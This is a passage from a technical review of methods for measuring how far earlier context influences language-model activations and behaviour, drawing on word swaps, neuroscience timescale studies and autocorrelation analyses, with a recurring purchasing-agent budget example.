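The same mixture fitted LLaMA, a larger and more recent model from Meta. Influence again lasted longer in later layers, but mainly because the power law's share grew. The two rates of decline changed little. The untrained GPT-2's curves were flat except for a spike at distance zero, which probably comes from the connections that carry each word's activation up through the layers.

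### Swaps across a sentence boundary

Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured the drop in influence at sentence boundaries by joining five unrelated 12-word sentences into 60-word sequences, again without punctuation. They used only single-token words and kept the average size of the swap the same at every position, so they could compare pairs of words the same distance apart, some within one sentence and some on either side of a boundary. In the first layer, crossing a boundary made almost no difference (a median of 0.003 on their measure). By the last layer the median had risen to 0.074, while at other points in the sequence it stayed close to zero.

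The effect also appeared with sentences of 8 and 36 words and with strings of noun phrases. The drop was no larger between paragraphs than between sentences, but ChatGPT wrote the paragraphs for that test, and the topic didn't always change from one to the next.

In Liu and Ding's experiment, by contrast, the boundary effect depended mainly on punctuation. The two results may be compatible, because a jump between unrelated sentences is itself a cue to the boundary. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found a smaller but still clear drop in 84-word excerpts from real paragraphs.

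### Swapping a whole passage

In a passage swap, a researcher runs the model on the same segment twice, once after the passage that precedes it in the source text and once after an unrelated passage. The model's responses differ at the start of the segment and usually converge further in, as more of the recent text is the same in both runs. The researcher repeats this with many segments and unrelated passages, and reports how far into the segment the difference falls to half its initial size or below another threshold.

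Chien and Honey (2020), in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, used this design to measure how long earlier speech affects the brain. One group heard a spoken story in its original order and another heard it with the segments rearranged, so both heard the same 20-second segments but with different speech before them. Each group provided 31 usable scans. At each moment, they correlated the two groups' spatial patterns of activity in each brain region. They defined a region's alignment time as the time when this correlation reached half its maximum.

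Early auditory areas aligned after about 4 seconds, and some higher areas took 10 seconds or more. The lag in blood flow carries some of the previous segment's signal into the next, so the 4 seconds can't be taken literally. But this lag differs between regions by only 1–2 seconds, too little to explain differences of up to 8 seconds in alignment time.

The experiment also answers part of Carvalho and Kriegeskorte's objection to the scrambling studies, that higher areas might stop tracking a story that makes no sense. Disengagement alone would make the correlation between groups lower in higher areas, but the correlation would still rise at the same time everywhere. Chien and Honey simulated disengagement and found that it couldn't produce the differences in timing. It may still play some part, since responses at the temporo-parietal junction, one of the higher areas, were more consistent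 among people who heard the intact story.

### Building up context and forgetting it

Chien and Honey also measured the reverse case, in which the groups heard the same segment and then different ones. The groups' brain responses started out similar and drifted apart. Alignment time shows how long a brain region takes to build up a shared context when people start with different ones, and separation time shows how long it takes to lose a shared context once the input differs.

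A simple memory would take equally long to do both. Suppose a region's state c is a weighted sum of its previous state and the new input x:

$$c_{t+1}=\rho\,c_t+\beta\,x_t$$

After n steps, the old context contributes $\rho^n$ of its original amount. If ρ = 0.9, half of it is gone after about seven steps, whether the two groups are converging on the same input or diverging on different inputs. In a simulation with several such memories, alignment and separation times had a correlation of 0.99 across regions. In the brain data, the correlation across 70 regions was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Noisy separation times could also produce a correlation near zero, but the averaged curves support a real lack of correlation, because regions that aligned slowly separated about as fast as the others.

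Chien and Honey explain the asymmetry with a gate. In their model, each region blends new input with its context but overwrites the context when the input is surprising, as at the start of a new event. Dominey (2021), in *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir*, reproduced the asymmetry with a network of fixed, random recurrent connections, where groups of units built up context at different speeds but forgot it at the same speed. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't establish that the brain has a gate.

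The same distinction matters for an agent. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent start with budgets of $5,000 and $50,000, and the user later tells both that the budget is now $2,000. Alignment time is how long the copies then take to behave alike. If the copies start with the same budget and later receive different ones, separation time is how long they take to behave differently. An agent might adopt a new budget at once but still show traces of the old one hundreds of steps later, and a researcher who measured only separation time would miss them.

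The researcher would also need a baseline to measure separation in a language model's activations, because any two English passages produce somewhat similar activations even with no shared context. The passage-swap experiments on language models described below measured only alignment.

### Long timescales in a few units

Chien, Honey and Jinhan Zhang then adapted the method to LSTMs in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". The model read the second part after the real first part and after each of 30 passages from elsewhere in the novel. For each unit in the network's upper layer, they defined the timescale as the number of words before the difference in activation halved.

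About 70% of the 635 units had timescales under 3 words, and only 13% had timescales over 7. Some of these still differed clearly after more than 20 words. One of the long-timescale units was a "syntax unit" that earlier researchers had found by studying how the network tracks sentence structure, but most of the others had no known function. A network that reads individual characters had a similar distribution, with fewer than 15% of its units above 10 characters.

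These numbers are much smaller than the 200 tokens Khandelwal and colleagues reported for a different LSTM, but the two measures aren't comparable because a half-distance doesn't capture the tail of the curve.

The timescales correlated at 0.82 with those measured on Wikipedia text, and at 0.83 with those measured by cutting sentences at the 15th word instead of at ", and". But when a full stop separated the two parts, most units had timescales near zero, so the network apparently discards most of its context at the end of a sentence. It may have learned to do this in training. Its Wikipedia test set consists of unrelated sentences, and if the training text did too, earlier sentences would not have helped it predict later ones.

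The researchers also shuffled the words of the first part instead of replacing it. Most units had about the same timescale either way, so they seem to retain which words occurred but little about their order. Almost all the exceptions were long-timescale units, in which replacing the passage had a longer-lasting effect than shuffling it.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full repetition of either procedure on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent of a word swap on recent models is *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which introduced typos that changed one token in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The resulting change in the activation's direction fell below 15% of its initial size within about 10 tokens. This resembles the steep early part of the GPT-2 curve, but the paper tracked the change for only 30 tokens, too few to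 show much of a tail.

The closest recent passage swap is in Xiang's *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which tested small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models from 2023 and 2024 on a laptop. Xiang took pairs of short prompts, added the same human-written text after both prompts in each pair, and compared the activations for up to 1,024 tokens (2,048 for Qwen). The study used 100 pairs of each of four kinds: sentences that differed in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences.

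Beyond the first few layers, the difference declined roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.7. In the last layer of the largest Pythia model, each doubling of the distance removed about a third of the remaining difference, compared with a fifth before training. If the trained model's rate continued, the difference would shrink by another factor of about 20 between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens. This is a very long extrapolation, and in the Qwen models the decline had already slowed in most layers by 2,048 tokens.

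Influence also faded with distance in Xiang's untrained models, but stayed flat in Skrill and Norman-Haignere's untrained GPT-2. Differences in experimental design probably explain some of this gap. Xiang kept the swapped text at the start, so it made up a smaller share of the context as the text grew, whereas Skrill and Norman-Haignere averaged over swaps throughout the sequence.

Xiang attributes the decline mainly to this shrinking share, or dilution. If attention were uniform, a prompt of P tokens would receive a share P/(P+t) of it after t further tokens. To test this, Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel the dilution. In one trained model, the exponent in the last layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equal boost to the opening of the following text lowered it only to 0.53. Both changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, so they are more useful for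 explaining the decline than for preventing it.

Xiang also proves that in a broad class of transformers the difference must eventually decline almost in proportion to 1/t, given certain limits on attention scores and activations. The proof doesn't give a usable estimate of reach, because for a prompt of about 28 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, the bound would become informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens.

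Even when the text after it is held fixed, a swapped prompt can affect later activations by two routes. A later token can attend to the prompt itself, or to tokens in between whose activations already reflect the prompt. In an untrained Pythia model, nearly all the long-range difference in the deeper layers came through the tokens in between. After training, about half did, but the exact split means little because the two contributions partly cancelled. Both routes are part of the direct effect, because the model hasn't written anything different.

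In a small additional test, Xiang let the models write their own continuations. After 512 tokens, a classifier that read only a short stretch of the generated text could identify the prompt's language 81–84% of the time, against 50% by chance. It could not identify a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. When the continuation was fixed, the activations did not retain the prompt's language in any special way, so the language probably survived because each new word followed others in the same language. A passage swap with fixed text would miss this relayed effect.

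### Choosing the replacement

A larger replacement produces a larger change, but not necessarily a longer-lasting one. In the last layer of the smallest Pythia model, the exponent was 0.69 for one-word changes and 0.70 for unrelated sentences. The size of the replacement can still affect the measured reach if the threshold is absolute. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the initial change roughly triples the distance at which it falls to a given level. Dividing by the initial change, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere did, removes this effect but also hides which replacement had the larger effect on the model.

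Even the smallest word swaps may not be negligible. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) examined the replacements that changed the input least in BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. The resulting difference in activations still grew through most of the layers. Comparing layers this way requires care, because activations in many transformers get larger with depth, and so do the differences between them. For this reason, *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) measures the angle between activations instead of the distance.

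The replacement should also be plausible. If the purchasing agent's budget changes from "$5,000" to "$purple", the model may respond to the nonsense and not to the loss of the limit. Ideally, the replacement also has the same number of tokens as the original, so that the later text doesn't change position. Changing the budget to $8,000 is convenient because it alters one digit and still leaves the agent enough money for the $600 lens.

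As with average loss, the average influence of words 200,000 tokens back could be close to zero even if a budget stated there determines what the model buys. To measure how far back the budget can be and still affect the purchase, the researcher has to swap the budget itself for a different one and vary the amount of text after it.

How quickly the effect of a change fades also depends on the text that follows it. When Xiang put the sentences of the continuation in random order, the exponent for one-word changes in the largest Pythia model fell from 0.60 to 0.48, meaning the effect faded more slowly. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material to attend to, but didn't test this. If that explanation is right, filling the gap between the budget and the purchase with random text could make the budget appear to influence the model over a longer distance than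 it would in a real log.

The method of averaging also affects the curve. Xiang mainly averaged the differences over several continuations before measuring their size, so changes in different directions cancelled out. Measuring the size of each difference before averaging gave a slower decline in the deeper layers, with exponents of 0.52–0.57 instead of 0.58–0.67 in the smallest Pythia. The first method measures how long a consistent effect of the prompt lasts, while the second also counts effects that vary between continuations.

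### Activations and behaviour

An activation can change without any change in behaviour. The typos in David and colleagues' experiment rotated the activation at the altered token by 43–56° on average, although such typos usually leave a model's answer essentially the same. Part of the reason is that the output depends on only some directions in the activation. If the agent is about to name one of two lenses, the change in its preference between them is approximately

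$$\Delta(z_A-z_B)\approx (w_A-w_B)\cdot\Delta h$$

where z is the score of each option before the model converts scores to probabilities, w is the list of weights that produces it, and Δh is the change in the last layer's activation. A large Δh at right angles to $w_A-w_B$ leaves the preference unchanged. A small one along it can reverse the choice if the options were nearly tied.

Removing a long-lasting activation is one way to test whether it matters. In the LSTM study, the researchers disabled two small groups of mostly long-timescale units and, for comparison, equal numbers of random units. Disabling one group of 9 units made the network worse at predicting words in general, while disabling the other group of 10 made it worse only at predicting the last words of sentences, where more context has accumulated. The researchers call these tests preliminary, but the tests are better evidence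 than the timescales alone that the network uses what these units retain.

For the agent, the simplest solution is to measure the choice of lens directly. Xiang cites a study in which Marklová and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary text by calculating the probability of a fixed piece of generated text under different prompts. They found that the prompt's influence faded as the text got longer. Activations are more useful for finding where in the network the influence disappears.

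### Very small changes

Gradient-based sensitivity is the limit of a word swap as the change becomes very small. A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient gives the rate at which an output y would change if the researcher adjusted the embedding x of a token d places back:

$$g(d)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_{t-d}}\right\rVert$$

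Swapping one word shows how the change affects every later position. A researcher can instead compute the gradient of one output, which measures how sensitive that output is to every earlier token and takes a single backward pass through the network. With access to the model's weights and enough memory, they could therefore check all 200,000 tokens of the agent's log at once.

However, the agent never encounters very small changes to an embedding. Its budget is $5,000 or $8,000, and the points between those embeddings don't correspond to any text. The gradient can also be misleading when the model is confident. For a choice between two options, the probability p changes with the difference in scores at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. An agent that is 99% sure to buy the cheaper lens may therefore look insensitive to its budget, even if an $8,000 limit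 would change its choice. Measuring the scores instead of the probabilities avoids this problem, but attention weights can saturate in the same way inside the network.

Once the model is writing its own text, a tiny change may have no effect for a while and then alter everything that follows. *Chaos in reason* (2026) introduced changes of about one part in ten thousand and counted the tokens until two runs chose different words. Some pairs never diverged within the length tested. A gradient at the start can't predict when, or whether, two runs will diverge. It is more useful for finding the parts of a log that might affect the purchase, which the researcher can then test with real swaps.

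## Autocorrelation and intrinsic timescales

Autocorrelation needs only one recording, whereas truncation, scrambling and swaps compare a model's responses to an original and an altered context. A researcher records a signal over time, such as one activation value, and measures how strongly it correlates with its own earlier values. The intrinsic timescale is how long this correlation lasts. The method works even on a finished agent run if someone saved the activations. However, similarity over time is only weak evidence that a model's behaviour depends on earlier context.

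### Computing a timescale

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. To find a neuron's timescale, researchers divide a recording into short bins, count the spikes in each bin, and correlate the counts with those k bins earlier:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t-k}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the count in bin t, $\bar y$ is the average count and T is the number of bins. The researchers then reduce this curve to one number. Wu and Gollo (2024), in *Dendrites contribute to the gradient of intrinsic timescales*, describe the two usual ways. For electrical recordings, researchers fit an exponential with a free amplitude A and offset B, where Δt is the bin length and τ is the timescale:

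$$r_k\approx A\,e^{-k\Delta t/\tau}+B$$

Brain scanners take a measurement only every second or two, which leaves few points for fitting a curve to the autocorrelation. Researchers therefore often estimate the timescale from the area under the autocorrelation curve up to the lag where it first reaches zero.

The simplest signal with a known timescale is a first-order process, in which each value is a fixed fraction m of the previous one plus random input, $y_{t+1}=m\,y_t+u_{t+1}$. Its autocorrelation at lag k is $r_k=m^k$, so its timescale is −1/ln(m) steps. With m = 0.9, the timescale is 9.5 steps. The area under the autocorrelation curve is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9, so the two methods give nearly the same timescale.

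The area under the autocorrelation and the timescale from an exponential fit can disagree when a signal has several timescales. Suppose 90% of the autocorrelation decays with a timescale of 20 milliseconds and 10% with a timescale of 2 seconds. The area is then about 218 milliseconds, which matches neither timescale. An exponential fitted to the first 100 milliseconds gives about 20 milliseconds, because the offset B absorbs the slow part.

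The amplitude A matters because noise lowers the whole curve. *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* (Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) shows that recording only some of the neurons in a network weakens the correlation at every lag by the same factor and leaves the timescale unchanged. If m = 0.9 but noise halves every correlation, the correlation at the first lag is 0.45, which on its own would imply a timescale of 1.3 steps. The correlation still falls by 10% from each lag to the next, so a fit across several lags recovers the correct timescale.

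### Timescales across the brain

The best-known result is a hierarchy of timescales in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which Murray and colleagues reported in primates in 2014. Timescales are short in sensory areas, intermediate in association areas and longest in prefrontal cortex, according to the summary in *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* (Zeraati, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Temporal receptive windows lengthen in roughly the same order but can be much longer. Spitzner and colleagues give a range of 50 to 500 milliseconds for intrinsic timescales, whereas some areas in the story experiments needed whole paragraphs of 38 seconds. So a short intrinsic timescale doesn't mean that an area uses only that much past input.

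Shi, Zeraati and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to 223 areas of the mouse brain in *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*. They used ten-minute recordings of 27,960 neurons in mice that were sitting still with nothing to look at, and counted spikes in 5-millisecond bins. A single exponential didn't fit many of the curves, so they fitted mixtures of up to four. The fit was good for only 41% of the neurons, because noise or rhythmic activity dominated the rest. Half of the well-fitted neurons had two timescales, and only 37% had one. To compare neurons, they averaged each neuron's timescales, weighting each by its contribution to the curve.

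The typical neuron in the midbrain and hindbrain had a timescale about five times longer than one in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. Across 36 cortical areas, the correlation between timescale and position in the anatomical hierarchy was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. The correlation was not significant in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. The rule that "higher" areas have longer timescales holds only loosely in the cortex and fails elsewhere.

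Timescales also differed widely between neurons in the same area. In every major part of the brain, the longest timescales followed a power law with an exponent near 2, although a log-normal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, fitted about as well. A few very slow neurons dominate the mean of such a distribution, which is a good reason to report medians.

Timescales seem to be related to function. In the mouse data, neurons that responded to the animal's choice or reward had longer timescales than other neurons, while those that responded to the visual stimulus did not. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which using light to switch off frontal areas of the cortex disrupted the use of evidence over longer periods than switching off sensory areas did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened.

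### Timescales change with the task

Zeraati and colleagues found that the timescale of a group of neurons can change from one trial to the next. They recorded from V4, a visual area, in monkeys that had to detect a small change on a screen. A cue indicated where the change was likely to occur. The neurons' activity had a fast timescale of about 5 milliseconds and a slow one. When the monkeys attended to the part of the screen that the recorded neurons respond to, without preparing to look there, the slow timescale rose from an average of 115 milliseconds to 141, and the fast one didn't change. The slow timescale also correlated with the monkeys' reaction times.

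The brain's wiring can't have changed between trials, but in the network model that best matched the recordings, slightly increasing the connections' effective strength was enough to lengthen the slow timescale. A language model's parameters are also fixed during use, but its activations may still have different timescales in different tasks. A timescale measured on Wikipedia text may therefore not apply when the model is buying laboratory equipment.

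A neuron's intrinsic timescale also can't be used to tell how long an event affects the neuron. A separate timescale describes how long the neuron's average response to a task event lasts. Zeraati and colleagues cite a study in which the two timescales were uncorrelated across individual neurons in every cortical area examined.

### Short recordings give short timescales

The formula for $r_k$ subtracts the recording's own average. In a short recording, that average follows the signal's slow fluctuations, so subtracting it removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. The measured correlations at lags 1 to T − 1 add up to exactly −½ for any data. For the process with m = 0.9 they should add up to 9, so the measured curve has to fall too fast and then go negative.

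Spitzner and colleagues use a classical approximation for the size of this bias at the first lag:

$$\text{average } r_1\approx m-\frac{1+3m}{T}$$

The table shows what it implies for m = 0.9, whose true timescale is 9.5 steps.

| Samples | Average correlation at lag 1 | Implied timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.826 | 5.2 steps |
| 100 | 0.863 | 6.8 steps |
| 500 | 0.893 | 8.8 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.896 | 9.1 steps |

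With 50 samples, the timescale implied by the average correlation is little more than half the true one. Estimates from individual recordings would scatter widely around that value.

For longer timescales the approximation simplifies, and the ratio of the estimated to the true timescale is about 1/(1 + 4τ/T), with τ in steps. If one of the purchasing agent's activations has a true timescale of 100 steps, a 500-step run covers only five timescales, and the estimate would be about 56 steps. A researcher who compared 100-step runs with 500-step runs would find longer timescales in the longer runs, even if the agent behaved identically in both.

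### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to record for longer. Spitzner and colleagues recommend at least ten times the expected timescale, but a single recording of that length still gives an estimate about 30% too low, so they also recommend pooling. A researcher with 50 recordings made under the same conditions can subtract the average of all 50 from each one, instead of its own average. In simulations, this almost removed the bias.

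Pooling works only if every recording has the same expected level. If one agent run is about buying microscopes and another is about chemicals, some activations will be higher throughout the first run. Subtracting the pooled average doesn't remove this constant difference, which then looks like a correlation that never decays. Spitzner and colleagues suggest calculating the timescale both ways, since agreement is a sign that the recordings are long enough.

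Zeraati and colleagues used a Bayesian method that doesn't require calculating the bias. They simulated recordings as long as the real one, using many candidate timescales, and kept the candidates whose autocorrelation curves resembled the real curve. The simulated curves have the same bias as the real one, so the bias doesn't distort the comparison. The remaining candidates also give a range of plausible timescales, and the method can test whether one timescale is enough to describe a recording or two are needed. The results depend on how closely the simulated process resembles the real one.

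The newest method improves the autocorrelation itself. In *iSTTC*, Pochinok, Hanganu-Opatz and Chini (2026) avoid bins and work with the exact spike times. They make two copies of the recording, A and B, shift one by the lag, and calculate

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{P_A-T_B}{1-P_A T_B}+\frac{P_B-T_A}{1-P_B T_A}\right)$$

$P_A$ is the share of spikes in A that fall close to a spike in B, and $T_B$ is the share of the recording that lies close to any spike in B. If the spikes in the two copies were unrelated, these shares would be about equal and the result would be near zero.

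Pochinok and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated neurons with known timescales of 50 to 300 milliseconds. On continuous ten-minute recordings, its errors were about 8% smaller than the standard method's. When they used only forty one-second pieces of each recording, as many experiments do, its errors were 17.5% smaller than those of the usual method for such data, but both methods' errors were roughly ten times larger than on the continuous recordings. The Bayesian method did better on the short pieces, mainly because it avoided extreme overestimates, but it took 212 seconds per neuron instead of 0.04.

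In mouse recordings, drawing a different random set of one-second pieces changed which brain areas appeared slowest. The choice of estimator matters much less than having long, continuous recordings. For a language model, one long run is therefore more useful than many short excerpts, provided the text stays similar in character throughout.

### Autocorrelation in language models

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, applied autocorrelation to whole activations. They subtract the average activation at each position, taken over many texts, and rescale so that the average squared length is 1. The autocorrelation of layer ℓ at a lag of k tokens is then the average dot product between two activations:

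$$c_\ell(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-k}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big]$$

For the raw input tokens, autocorrelation measures how much more often than chance the same token appears at both positions. In deeper layers, it measures anything the model represents at both positions, such as the topic, but only if the model uses the same direction at both. It would miss the $5,000 budget if the model represented it in one direction at step 1 and another at step 500.

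Cagnetta and Acevedo first trained a five-layer transformer on an artificial language in which a tree of hidden symbols generates each 32-token sentence. Each hidden symbol generates a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. In layers 3 and 4, the autocorrelation fell in steps, dropping when the lag reached one of these block lengths. In layer 4, for example, it fell by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. They also estimated how strongly each activation represented each hidden symbol. Symbols that the layer represented at both of the positions being compared accounted for most of the autocorrelation. During training, the steps appeared at the shortest lags first, then at longer ones as the network learned larger blocks.

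They then measured five pretrained models (Pythia-160M, two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) on Wikipedia articles and a mixed collection of English text. At any lag, autocorrelation was generally higher in deeper layers. In the shallowest layers it disappeared within a few tokens, while in the deepest it levelled off and stayed above zero across the whole text.

### Order or shared content

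A curve that never reaches zero could indicate very long memory, or it could mean that all the tokens in a text have something in common. To find out which, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the activations within each text. In Gemma 2 2B, the curve became flat but stayed above zero, and it was still higher in deeper layers. The long tail therefore comes from a component that is constant throughout each text, such as its topic or style, rather than from a slow decay.

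Subtracting each text's own average removes this component. The remaining autocorrelation grows through the first half of the network and then levels off, so the steady rise in the deepest layers reflects only shared content. Subtracting the average over many texts leaves constant differences between texts in the curve, but subtracting each text's own average also removes real fluctuations on timescales longer than the text. Spitzner and colleagues describe the same choice between averages for neurons.

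For an agent, the shared component could be very large, because every step of a purchasing run involves similar material. A researcher should at least run the shuffling test before drawing conclusions from a long autocorrelation tail.

A single timescale makes sense only if the autocorrelation is stationary, meaning that it depends on the lag and not on position in the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that this doesn't hold in the two pretrained models they examined. The autocorrelation at a given lag varied with position, and the activations took up more dimensions as the context grew. A timescale measured over the first 50 steps of an agent's run might therefore be wrong for the last 50.

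They also reconstructed each activation from the best-fitting combination of earlier ones, and found that 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance. This figure measures predictability, which could be high because neighbouring activations reflect the same topic.

### Persistent features

Cagnetta and Acevedo looked for what stays the same from token to token, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break an activation down into a few active "features" out of many thousands. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured each feature's persistence, the number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active, and averaged it over the 1,000 most active features in each layer.

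Persistence increased with depth, most steeply in the first half of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence rose from 1.1 tokens to 1.8, but it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 when the researchers shuffled the tokens. More frequent activation can't explain the increase, because shuffling doesn't change how often a feature is active. These values are very small for a paper whose title refers to long memory. Even when the researchers ignored one-token gaps, fewer than 1% of the features in any layer lasted more than 25 tokens on average. The texts for this measurement were at most 225 tokens long, so it couldn't have detected features that last for thousands.

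Layers with more persistent features also had more total autocorrelation. Across the layers of each model, the correlation between mean persistence and the area under the autocorrelation curve was between 0.59 and 0.92. Subtracting each text's average increased this correlation in most models but reduced it in Gemma 2 9B. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate across layers, and the smallest model contributed only about six layers.

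The researchers therefore also removed features directly. They chose long stretches of text in which a persistent feature stayed active, subtracted that feature from the activations and recalculated the autocorrelation within the stretch. Removing one persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation by 3–13%, depending on the model and text. Removing three lowered it by 4–24%, and removing all active features lowered it by 44–68%. Removing a feature that was active at the start but didn't persist changed it by less than 1%.

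The comparison isn't quite fair, because persistent features also tend to be stronger. In Gemma 2 9B, the persistent feature typically accounted for 1.2% of the activation's squared length, against 0.3% for the non-persistent one. More importantly, the researchers changed the recorded activations but didn't run the rest of the model on them, so the experiment shows which features produce the autocorrelation but not whether the model's output depends on them.

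A July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues measures something closer to the model's output. It proposes that language models have a "global workspace" that carries abstract content along the context. According to Cagnetta and Acevedo, the study used the model's response to small changes to identify the dominant concept at each position, and found that this concept's autocorrelation was highest in the intermediate layers. This fits the result Cagnetta and Acevedo got after subtracting each text's average better than the steady rise they found before subtracting it.

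### From correlation to dependence

Spitzner and colleagues describe the intrinsic timescale as the time for which a perturbation "reverberates" within a network. This interpretation assumes that the network receives random input, with no correlation between one moment and the next, whereas successive words in a text are correlated. If the interpretation did hold for language models, researchers could measure reach without changing the context.

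Two units can have the same output autocorrelation even if only one of them depends on past inputs. Suppose each unit produces one number per step. The first copies its current input, which varies slowly, with an autocorrelation of $0.9^k$ at a lag of $k$ steps. The second receives completely random input and adds it to 0.9 times its own previous output. Both outputs have an autocorrelation of $0.9^k$ and a timescale of 9.5 steps, so measuring their autocorrelation can't distinguish them. Changing the input 10 steps back, while keeping all later inputs the same, doesn't affect the first unit's current output, but it changes the second unit's by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, times the change in input.

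Autocorrelation can also miss dependence on old input. Suppose a third unit receives random input and outputs whatever it received exactly 10 steps earlier. Its output has no autocorrelation at any lag above zero, but it depends completely on that old input.

| Unit | Autocorrelation at lag 10 | Share of a change 10 steps back that reaches the output |
|---|---|---|
| Copies slowly varying input | 0.35 | 0 |
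| Accumulates random input | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Repeats random input after 10 steps | 0 | 1 |

In the purchasing agent, an activation that represents the current page's product type would behave like the first unit while the agent reads one catalogue after another. An activation that tracks recent spending might behave like the second. Attention makes something like the third possible, because a model can go hundreds of steps without attending to the budget and then attend to it when it has to choose a lens.

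A network trained on Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial language depended on distant tokens even though its final layer had little autocorrelation at long lags. A network that ignored the first half of each sentence could predict the last token with an average loss of 0.201 nats at best. The trained network reached 0.156, so it must have used tokens at least 16 positions back. In its final layer, however, the autocorrelation at most lags beyond 8 was no more than a few times the noise floor. That layer mostly represented the next token, which changes from position to position. This result comes from one small network, but it shows that a short autocorrelation does not prove a short reach.

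Neuroscientists reduce the first problem by recording animals at rest, as Shi and colleagues did, so that changes in sensory input contribute less to the correlation. A language model has no resting state, because every activation is a response to some text. The closest equivalent is to give it random tokens, which are uncorrelated with each other. Any autocorrelation would then come from the model, but the model might process random tokens very differently from an agent's log.

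The measure also can't separate direct effects from relayed ones. If the agent writes "stay within budget" in its notes every ten steps, a feature for budgets may stay active throughout the run. The autocorrelation will then be high whether the agent is still using the user's message or only its latest note.

### Does autocorrelation predict the response to a change?

In some systems, correlations do show how a change spreads. For example, the accumulating unit's autocorrelation at lag $k$ and its response to a change $k$ steps back are both $0.9^k$. In physics, fluctuation–dissipation relations extend this idea to systems in equilibrium, where spontaneous fluctuations determine the response to a small push. Transformers aren't equilibrium systems, and Cagnetta and Acevedo see no reason to assume that such a relation holds for them. They leave open whether layers with longer autocorrelation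 also carry the effects of a change further along the context.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that swapping words had longer-lasting effects in the later layers of GPT-2, and Cagnetta and Acevedo found more autocorrelation in the later layers of their five models. Both measures were also roughly flat across layers in untrained networks. Cagnetta and Acevedo think this happens in their case because attention is almost uniform before training, so it mixes the whole context into every activation. But these experiments used different models and texts, and two quantities can both increase with depth for unrelated reasons.

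A better test would measure both curves in the same model on the same text, and check whether a layer or feature with unusually long autocorrelation for its depth also has an unusually long response to swaps. If it did, researchers could use autocorrelation to find the activations worth testing in a long agent run with little compute. Until someone runs this test, they can use autocorrelation timescales to decide where to look for dependence, but not to measure reach.

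### Memory horizons in agent communities

Some researchers have already used autocorrelation to make claims about memory in groups of agents. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a forum with more than 170,000 registered AI agents. They represented each word's meaning in each week by the words that appeared near it, and measured how far that meaning shifted from week to week. For the 200 words that shifted most, they correlated each shift with the next and interpreted the result as the community's "memory horizon".

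The correlation was between 0.17 and 0.19 on two agent platforms, MoltBook and Chirper, compared with 0.31 on Reddit and 0.62 on PTT, a Taiwanese forum. Lin and colleagues suggest that human communities build up shared meanings over time, whereas agents keep generating text from models that the conversations don't change.

They name several other possible explanations, including language, topic, the length of the time slices and the age of the community. Reddit is the fairest comparison, since it is in English and they could divide it into weeks and match some of the topics. PTT is much less comparable because it has 170 monthly movements, while MoltBook has only 7 weekly ones. The short-recording bias is therefore severe for MoltBook and negligible for PTT. The approximation given earlier isn't accurate for a series as short as MoltBook's, but it suggests that a true correlation of 0.5 could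 appear as about 0.14 with 7 values.

Age is harder to rule out, because the eight weeks of MoltBook data cover its entire history and the Reddit forums are years old. Lin and colleagues therefore examined the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a Reddit forum founded in 2025. Its correlation was 0.082, lower than either agent platform's, so by this measure the young human forum had the shorter "memory". The correlation rose to 0.22 over 15 weeks. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the eight-week figure was statistically significant and MoltBook's was not, but significance doesn't measure the size of a correlation. The gap between MoltBook and the older forums could therefore be largely due to age.

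The measure also has a built-in source of correlation. Two successive movements share a week, so if the estimate of a word's meaning is poor in that week, both movements will look large. The significance test allows for this by shuffling the weeks, but the reported correlations still include it. Even a clear difference between the forums would describe how a community's vocabulary changes, not how far back in its context any single agent's behaviour depends.

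## Tests of finding and using distant information

Most published figures for how much context a model can use come from tests in which a researcher hides a fact in a long text and asks the model about it. These tests need only questions and answers, so they work on commercial models that don't expose their activations or token probabilities. Their main weakness as a measure of reach is that the question tells the model what to look for.

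### How a needle test works

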